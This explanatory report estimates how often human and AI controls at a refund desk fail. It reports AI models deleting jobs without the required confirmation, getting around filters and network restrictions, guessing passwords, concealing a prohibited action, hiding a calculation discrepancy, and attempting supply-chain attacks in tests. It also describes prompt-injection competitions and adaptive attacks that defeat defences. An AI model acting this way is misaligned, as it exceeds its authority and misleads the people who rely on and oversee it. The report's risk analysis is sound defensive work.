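One widely used version is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. HEART assigns each adverse condition a multiplier, m, for its maximum effect. The assessor then judges what proportion of that effect, a, applies to the job. For two conditions, the calculation is:

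error rate = base rate × [(m₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1]

Suppose a clerk's work fits HEART's category for quick, routine tasks that need little skill, which has a base error rate of 2%. Time shortage can multiply errors by up to 11, and poor feedback from the system by up to 4. If the assessor judges that a fifth of the effect of time shortage and half of the effect of poor feedback apply, the multipliers become 3 and 2.5, and the error rate rises to 15%. A second assessor who agrees about feedback but thinks that half of the effect of time shortage applies would get 30%. The difference comes entirely from one judgement that neither assessor can easily check.

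Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983) gives a widely used estimate of how often checkers miss errors. It estimates that a person checking someone else's routine work against written materials has a 0.1 chance of missing an error, with an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.5.

To use this rate, the refund company also needs to know how many claims contain errors. Suppose the desk handles 20,000 claims a year and 1% contain an honest mistake, such as the wrong price. The clerks would then miss about 20 of the 200 mistakes, but the uncertainty range runs from 4 to 100. The company can use an estimate this rough to decide whether honest error deserves attention, but not to show that losses will stay below a limit.

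Much of the data behind such tables is expert judgement, and it concerns workers operating nuclear plants. The refund desk's own records are a better source. If the company rechecks a random sample of 500 approved claims and finds 10 that the desk should have refused, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.6%. The person rechecking will miss some errors too, so the true rate is probably a little higher.

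An average error rate also understates the risk from fraudsters. If clerks make most of their mistakes late on the Friday before a holiday, a fraudster can file false claims then.

### Dishonesty

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A few very large cases raised the average loss to about $1.46 million.

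The median loss was $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee and $475,000 when it was an owner or executive. The category closest to fraud by a refund clerk is "register disbursements", which includes false refunds at the till. Its median loss was $14,000 over 12 months, or about $1,200 a month. However, this category contains just 62 cases, and a clerk who approves claims online may be able to steal faster than a cashier.

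Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees and about a fifth from customers, so the refund desk should make it easy for both to report a suspicion. Frauds uncovered by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those the police told the organisation about.

Frauds that ended within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while those lasting more than five years had a median loss of over $1.1 million. Faster detection would probably have saved some of the difference, but part of it arises because executives' frauds both last longer and take more money per month.

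None of this gives the probability that a particular employee will commit fraud. ACFE asked each investigator for the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations with a reasonably certain culprit. The number of cases in such a survey is roughly:

employees × share who commit fraud × share of frauds detected × share of detected frauds reported to the survey

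Only the result, 2,402, is known. It would be the same whether 1 in 1,000 employees committed fraud and half were caught, or 1 in 100 did and 1 in 20 were caught. The survey can't distinguish these cases, even though ten times as many employees commit fraud in the second.

The selection of cases also affects the other figures. Asking for the largest case probably raises the median loss above that of a typical detected fraud. The median duration may understate how long frauds typically last, because the survey leaves out undetected frauds, which may still be running. The investigators' estimate that organisations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year is an opinion, and ACFE did not calculate it from the cases.

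A similar problem affects the warning signs of fraud. ACFE reports that 84% of culprits showed at least one behavioural "red flag", most often living beyond their means. But the survey has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles or expensive cars. Past conduct doesn't help much in identifying culprits either, since 85% had no known disciplinary record for fraud.

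The refund company can still use the survey to estimate how much a fraud would cost if one occurred, which is enough for a break-even calculation. Suppose monthly audits cost $3,000 a year and would prevent a $50,000 loss. They pay for themselves if the annual chance of such a fraud is above 6%. If the preventable loss is $14,000, the chance must be above about 21%.

### Applying a rate to another workplace

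A phishing simulation covers only part of a real attack. UC San Diego Health configured its email system to let the fake messages through, so its failure rates apply only to messages that reach an inbox. If a filter stops 90% of an attacker's messages and employees click on 10% of the rest, only 1% of the messages sent will produce a click. The trial also ended at the click, whereas a real attacker usually needs the victim to then enter a password or run a program.

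Real attackers have advantages too. The hospital took its messages from a supplier's library and sent one a month, while a criminal can try dozens, keep the most successful and follow up with a phone call. The simulated rate may therefore be too high or too low for real attacks, and a risk owner should use a range rather than the average. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their results come from only one healthcare organisation.

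How often people fail also depends on the surrounding procedure. Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware login keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, may be a better investment than more training. With these, employees might click as often as before but give away fewer passwords. Similarly, a refund clerk is less likely to be deceived by a caller posing as a regional manager if the company requires her to hang up and call back on a known number.

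A rate measured under one procedure may not hold under another. If the clerks used to read every claim themselves and now check recommendations drafted by a model, their old overpayment rate no longer applies, and the company has to measure the rate again.

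## Estimating how often AI components fail

A company that uses both a clerk and a model to handle refunds needs a failure rate for each. Most published rates for models concern prompt injection, because a tester can plant hostile instructions in a document and count how often the model follows them. Rates for mistakes made without an attack, and for models exceeding their authority, are scarcer and harder to apply.

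### How a prompt injection test works

A tester starts with a scenario, which consists of an ordinary task, a document an attacker could plausibly alter, and a harmful action the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios from a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one scenario, an agent checks an inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controls the text of a single marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

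The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, somewhat above their success rates, but their replies often revealed it. For a refund manager who would lose the money whether or not the reply revealed the action, the higher figure is the better estimate.

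Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks on a single exchange and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. But the rates may not be an upper bound for skilled attackers. They average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a skilled attacker could probably beat the average.

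The rate also depends on the type of attacker and the safeguards in place. A fixed attacker works through a prepared list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and revises the attack. Testers can run the model with or without safeguards, such as a filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions.

The table below shows how much these choices matter for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The figures come from the competition, Anthropic's browser tests, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers an older Gray Swan benchmark.

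| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacker | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Competition (Dziemian and colleagues) | People revising their attacks, usually with a duty to conceal them | 0.5% |
| Rerun of 2,679 attacks that had beaten at least one model (Dziemian and colleagues) | Fixed | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | A single "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Browser test without safeguards (Anthropic) | Adaptive, 100 attempts per scenario | 8.0% |
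| Browser test with safeguards (Anthropic) | Adaptive, 100 attempts per scenario | 1.4% |

The highest rate is 16 times the lowest, so a company can't look up a single failure rate for a model. It has to find the test that most resembles its own use.

### Results for Claude Opus 5

Developers differ in how much they publish. VentureBeat compared documents for three model families from early to mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings for Opus 4.8, OpenAI reported a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google reported nothing on injection for Gemini 3.x.

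Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports on the model's abilities and risks, contains some of the most detailed figures. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, a single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time.

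Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This would tend to make the competitors' models look more secure. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it used a fixed set of attacks, which the same document warns can give a false sense of security. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence on its own.

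Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their attacks. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting. A scenario is "broken" if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios broken | 0.18% of attempts; 4 of 40 broken |
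| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts; 1 of 14 broken | 0.25% of attempts; 1 of 14 broken |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 broken | No attempts; 0 of 129 broken |

In coding, the attacker broke nearly a third of the scenarios, although only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Someone trying to steal from a refund desk needs only one success, so 199 failed attempts don't matter to them if nobody notices. The risk owner should therefore ask how many scenarios the attacker broke and how many attempts it took.

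The coding attacker had also practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the results, it was still setting up a bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the latest model directly for rewards.

An AI component that does well in one setting may do badly in another. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attack attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in coding, but 29.7% succeeded in browser use. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 in browser use was 0.93%, lower than against Opus 5. A refund desk whose agent reads customers' web pages should therefore ignore the coding figures.

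The available figures for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol are less informative. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attacks that a user typed directly and 97.13% of those in outside material such as documents and emails. Cross took the 97.13% from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. It can't be compared with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because no number of attempts is stated. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is at least plausible, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6. The refund desk needs the indirect figure because refund claims are outside material.

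### What zero successes can show

The browser result with safeguards attracted attention because no attack worked. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this result and noted that it holds only with the safeguards switched on. But a test can record no successful attacks even when the true success rate is above zero, just as a clerk can handle 129 claims without a mistake and still make one on the next.

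Suppose attacks succeed with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with no successes, statisticians usually set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When n trials produce no successes, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Zero successes in 129 trials is therefore evidence that the true rate is below about 2.3% (3/129), and a risk owner should not enter zero in the calculation.

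It is safer to treat each scenario as one trial, so 2.3% is a limit on the share of scenarios that this attacker could break within ten attempts. Counting all 1,290 attempts as trials would lower the rule-of-three limit to 0.23%, but the ten attempts on each scenario are too similar to count as independent trials.

With the same safeguards, the attacker succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 in one of the 129 scenarios, and the corresponding upper limit is about 3.6%. The ranges for the two models overlap almost entirely, so this test can't establish that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 when the safeguards are on. The test gives much stronger evidence of a difference without safeguards, where the attacker succeeded in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5.

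The rule also requires the trials to be representative. Anthropic selected its 129 scenarios and the attacks in them. If fraudsters find a method that none of those attacks used, or if the refund desk's website differs from all 129 scenarios, the 2.3% limit no longer applies. Security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar distinction in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

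To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a company would need to test about 3,000 independent scenarios without a single failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000. Few companies can run tests this large, so testing alone will rarely justify giving a model unlimited access to the refund account.

### Repeated attempts

If attempts were independent, the formula for an attacker who writes to n employees, 1 − (1 − p)^n, would also apply to an attacker who makes n attempts on one model. The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 can be used to test this assumption.

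| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once the attacker has broken the easy ones, most further attempts on the rest fail.

In a simple model that reproduces the curve, 63% of scenarios have a weakness that each attempt exploits with a probability of 7.5%, and the other 37% have no weakness. The attacker would then succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. Other mixtures would fit these three numbers too. For example, each attempt on the other 37% might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which would barely change these results but would matter to an attacker who made 10,000 attempts.

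The results for Opus 5 are similarly uneven. In the computer use test without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. In coding, the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, but would have broken about 27 if each attempt had independently had a 0.56% chance of success.

This matters to a refund desk because the desk is only one scenario. Suppose it receives 200 hostile claims in a year and its AI model has the overall rate of 4.7%. On average, about nine attacks would succeed. But in the simple model above, about 15 would succeed if the desk had the weakness and none if it didn't. The company can't learn from any benchmark which group its desk belongs to, so it has to test the desk with its own instructions, documents and tools.

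A flattening curve is also less reassuring if attackers learn. In the public competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues think some of the steeper rises occurred when somebody found an effective approach and reused it. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker's first success on another system may therefore make it much easier to attack the refund desk successfully.

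### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each defence, using automated search, other machine-learning methods and human participants, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

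Some defences failed far more often against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. A model trained to resist injection failed against 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark and 96% of the adaptive ones. For two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. One filter held up somewhat better than the others, but adaptive attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

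Human attackers did better than the automated search. More than 500 people joined a competition that Nasr and colleagues organised. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, at least one of them succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. Counting one success among hundreds of people is lenient, but it is the relevant measure for a company whose website anybody can reach.

The 96% rate is a poor estimate of how often a casual customer will succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and sometimes let them see a filter's confidence score, which a refund desk would never show a customer. Few fraudsters are likely to have such resources. The researchers wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken, and did not measure the resources needed to break it. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

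But the same study shows that the original figures of 1% and 2% are nearly useless against a determined attacker. The result against a fixed list may be relevant if a fraudster could gain only $50 by fooling the model. If he could gain $500,000, the risk owner should assume that he will study the defence and will probably succeed, unless adaptive testers with a realistic budget have tried and failed.

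### Large collections of similar attacks

Vendors sometimes offer the size of a test as evidence, saying they tested an agent against thousands of attacks or trained it to resist thousands that once worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a reason to be suspicious of such counts.

Two automated attack tools were tested against a small open model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Two copies of the model were then trained, one to resist each collection of attacks, and tested on three types of attack that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. Its highest attack success rate across the three types was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

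The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method that He and colleagues tried. This evidence is limited because each test contained only 40 tasks. The difference between 47.5% and 27.5% is eight tasks, and the differences in the other three combinations are one or two. As Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports, the researchers had also picked tasks that simple attacks could already break on an unprotected model. The results undermine the assumption that larger collections are better, but they don't prove that larger collections are worse.

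He and colleagues think the tools kept finding new wordings for a few tricks. To check, they sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each tool's strategies accounted for a set of unseen attacks as its collection grew. For both tools, the score stopped rising early, even though successful attacks kept accumulating. This supports their explanation, although another language model did the scoring and nobody has checked its scores against human judgement. The researchers were also promoting their own tool, which rewards new strategies.

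The rule of three assumes independent trials, so repeating similar attacks can make its upper limit too low. Suppose a vendor reports that 3,000 attacks on its refund agent all failed. The rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on the attack success rate. But if the 3,000 attacks are rewordings of ten tricks, the number of independent trials is closer to ten, and the exact formula gives a limit of about 26%. A buyer should therefore ask how many distinct methods the testers used.

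The buyer should also ask whether the agent still does its job. An agent that stops work whenever a document looks suspicious will have a low attack success rate, but it will leave many customers without an answer. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a model completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and 15% afterwards.

### Honest mistakes

Honest mistakes happen without an attacker, so a company can measure their rate more easily, but only for its own work. Published results on other tasks are a poor guide. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on questions about short passages. The model chose correctly 81.6% of the time when the passage contained the answer, and every time when the right response was that the passage did not settle the question. The questions test for social bias, and Anthropic ran them without extended thinking, so a refund manager can't infer from the results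 that the model will misread 18% of receipts.

The type of mistake matters as much as the rate. Some of Opus 5's errors were answering that a question could not be settled when it could. At a refund desk, this mistake would send a valid claim back for more evidence, which annoys the customer but doesn't lose money directly. Confident answers without support are more dangerous. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the model's training and found a surprising number in which the model presented a guess as a firm conclusion.

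In one case from internal use, Opus 5 calculated 3,300 as the answer to a multiple-choice question, but that was not one of the options. It selected 3,600 and left out the subtotal that would have exposed the discrepancy. A clerk who reads only a model's explanation could miss a similar error and approve a wrong refund. To measure the error rate, the company therefore has to compare the model's recommendations with the receipts and payment records.

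The refund company could run the model on past claims for which it already knows the right decision. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 varied claims, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on its error rate, or 200 wrong recommendations a year at 20,000 claims a year. Running the same 50 claims six times would provide weaker evidence, because a model that misreads a receipt once will probably misread it again. The 300 claims should also include every common type of receipt, because a model that confuses the day and the month may be perfect on American receipts but wrong on most British ones.

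### Acting beyond authority

A model can also take unauthorised actions without being prompted by hostile text. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Opus 5 had instructions to get the user's confirmation in the current exchange before deleting anything. It treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient and deleted 120 jobs.

Anthropic monitors how its staff use its models in ordinary work. It found that Opus 5 and earlier versions of it tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In the cases Anthropic found, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service were even rarer. In one, an early version guessed common passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

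Even a rate below 0.01% per completion can matter, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in a single job. If each carried a 0.01% risk and the risks were independent, a job with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one attempt. A company whose agent produced a million completions a year could expect up to 100 attempts.

The denominator also includes completions in which the model had no restriction to get round. If a restriction blocks the task in only one completion in 1,000, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model tried to get round the restriction in 10% of those cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were. A refund agent that often reaches its payment cap might therefore misbehave in much more than 0.01% of its completions.

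The numerator includes only the attempts that monitoring detected. Monitoring would tend to miss unauthorised actions that look like normal work, such as a refund that the agent issues with a valid tool but no approval. It might also miss violations that the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Users can't be relied on to catch what monitoring misses. In one detected case, Opus 5 fetched a web page by a prohibited method and did not tell the user.

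A company can estimate how many violations its monitoring misses by planting known ones in the records. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted violations, they detect about 80%, so finding eight real violations would suggest that there are about ten. This assumes that real violations are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

Tests can create more opportunities for misconduct than ordinary use does, and their results vary widely with how the test is designed. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its later flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

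*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, contrasts that result with independent evaluations, which OpenAI also described. In those evaluations, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) and created fake identities. Both results could be accurate, because the tests may have given Astra different incentives to misbehave.

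Neither result gives a usable estimate for a refund desk, where the agent has no reason to attack anyone's software. But together they show that an agent can behave badly in one setting despite a perfect score in another. When OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, it added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Before the refund company gives an agent the payment tool, it should test the agent with that tool on a dummy account, including on claims that the agent can settle only by exceeding its authority.

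## Working out what several layers of defence are worth together

A company may know how often its clerk misses a false refund claim and how often its AI model does, but it also needs to know how often both will miss the same claim. For any two layers of defence, the chance that a false claim gets past both is:

P(first layer misses) × P(second layer misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two layers each miss 5% of false claims when tested alone. The product rule multiplies these rates to get the share that both miss, which is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. The rule holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that the second layer catches false claims the first one missed as often as it catches any others.

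That condition often fails. A fraudulent claim that the model misses is more likely than most to include a well-forged receipt, which may fool the clerk too. If the clerk misses half of the claims that the model missed, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many as the product rule predicts. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more controls fail for the same reason.

### The beta-factor model

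Nuclear engineers developed a simple correction to the product rule in the 1970s. They assumed that a fraction of each component's failures, β (beta), comes from causes that defeat every similar component at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of n checkers misses a share p of false claims, the share that gets past all of them is approximately:

βp + [(1 − β)p]^n

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of false claims, and a fifth of each one's misses have causes that affect both checkers. Both then miss the 1% of false claims with shared causes, and each separately misses another 4%. Together they miss about 1% + (4% × 4%), or 1.16%, nearly five times the 0.25% given by the product rule. A third checker of the same kind lowers the figure only to about 1.01%, and adding more can't bring it below 1%.

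| Share of misses with a common cause | Both of two checkers miss | All of three checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| 20% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |

Halving the common-cause share from 20% to 10% would reduce the chance that both checkers fail to about 0.70%, a bigger improvement than hiring a third checker. The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause defeats every checker, while a real one may defeat only two out of three. Few companies have enough records to estimate β, but a risk owner can still try several values and see whether the decision changes.

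Extra checkers also refuse more honest claims. If each checker wrongly refuses 2% of honest claims and any refusal is final, two checkers can refuse up to 4% of them and three up to 6%.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all and taking the majority answer. In their calculations, they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

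For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification and told them not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

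The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would predict about 126 such tests. A program written at the University of California, Irvine, failed all 323 tests that one from the University of Virginia failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

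Some of these programmers independently made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

A second program still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of about 700 tests in a million, while both programs in a pair failed on about 13, averaged across all possible pairs. The product rule would have predicted about 0.4. Pairing therefore cut failures by a factor of more than 50, compared with the predicted factor of nearly 2,000. Knight and Leveson had tested short programs for one application, and they concluded only that multi-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts.

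Checkers with nothing else in common may still fail on the same cases because some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Suppose 90% of false refund claims are crude and 10% are skilful forgeries. Each of two checkers misses 1% of the crude claims and 41% of the forgeries, or 5% of all false claims. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both miss 1.69% of all false claims, and almost all of these are forgeries. A fraudster who sends only skilful forgeries gets about 17% of them past both checkers. The company would do better to compare each receipt with its own sales records than to have a third person look at the photograph of it.

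### Extra guards and extra approvers

People who work together also change each other's behaviour. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure. An added guard might be an insider working for the attackers, guards might relax because they expect their colleagues to stay alert, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks.

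In a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) showed that the size of these effects matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of stopping an attack are otherwise independent, two guards are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, protection rises to nearly 100%.

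Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data showing which curve is right, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already run. He also gave reasons why more guards may help. A larger force can require two people for any critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, a later simulation study, found support for the insider and shirking effects but not for overconfidence on its own. But a simulation's results also depend on its assumptions. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to measure what an extra approver adds, but it does not establish that extra approvers usually do harm.

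Approvers can fail together, as they did at Citibank. On 11 August 2020, the bank meant to pay lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Its rules required one person to enter the payment, another to check it and a third to approve it. According to the 2021 judgment in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, they had to enter an internal account number in three fields to keep the loan principal inside the bank, but all three people believed that filling in one was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but not how much.

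If each person had a 1% chance of missing such an error, the product rule would put the chance of all three missing it at one in a million. But they shared a mistaken belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. A fourth person with the same belief would probably have approved the payment too. A program that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have shown that the payment was more than 100 times too large. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank won its case against them only on appeal in 2022.

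### Models that make the same mistakes

Having one AI model check another may not prevent shared errors, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

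Part of this agreement on wrong answers may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, rather than because the models are similar. The cause makes little difference to a refund desk that relies on one model to catch the other's errors.

Buying the checker from another company helps less than one might expect. In the first dataset, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Models from different companies may also be closely related. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim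 and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The 60% figure can't be used as β because it leaves out how often both models are wrong. Suppose a drafting model gets 5% of refund claims wrong. A second model works out its own answer to every claim and also gets 5% wrong overall, but it gets 30% wrong of the claims the first model got wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer in 60% of these joint errors, they will agree on a wrong answer for 5% × 30% × 60%, or 0.9%, of all claims. If their errors were independent and three wrong answers were equally likely, the figure would be about 0.08%, so agreement between the models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right than the product rule implies. The check is still worth having because the models disagree on most of the first model's errors, and the desk can send disagreements to a clerk.

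Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, which lost marks wherever they were right and it was wrong. A company that measures its refund model's error rate by comparing its answers with another model's may therefore underestimate it.

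The overlap may be growing. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of models that evaluate job applicants, suggests that post-training can make models' biases more alike, particularly those about age. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour, and the study recommends that they use more varied data and methods for it.

An attacker can also defeat both models with one instruction hidden in the customer's letter, if the checking model reads the letter too. In the public prompt injection competition, nearly identical attacks worked on nine different models. The checker should therefore receive only the facts it needs, such as the order number, the price and the proposed refund. If the check only compares those numbers, an ordinary program can do it without a language model.

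### When a person approves what an agent proposes

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. That person may not really be checking, even though this layer seems independent of the model. Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

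Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users' settings are more revealing. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

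Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the test software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a separate program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

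We can use these figures to test roughly whether a person and a machine fail independently. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. Adding the human check to the classifier therefore lowered the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with the 9.5% expected under the product rule. The human check added little, partly because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands and partly because they did even worse on the ones the classifier had missed.

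The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to show that users need fewer interruptions. But low stakes alone would not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

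Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try prompt injection attacks on coding agents with and without automatic review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, so the extra layer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None of the 720 attempts on each Claude model succeeded with automatic review, but on average only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows very little about what the reviewer added.

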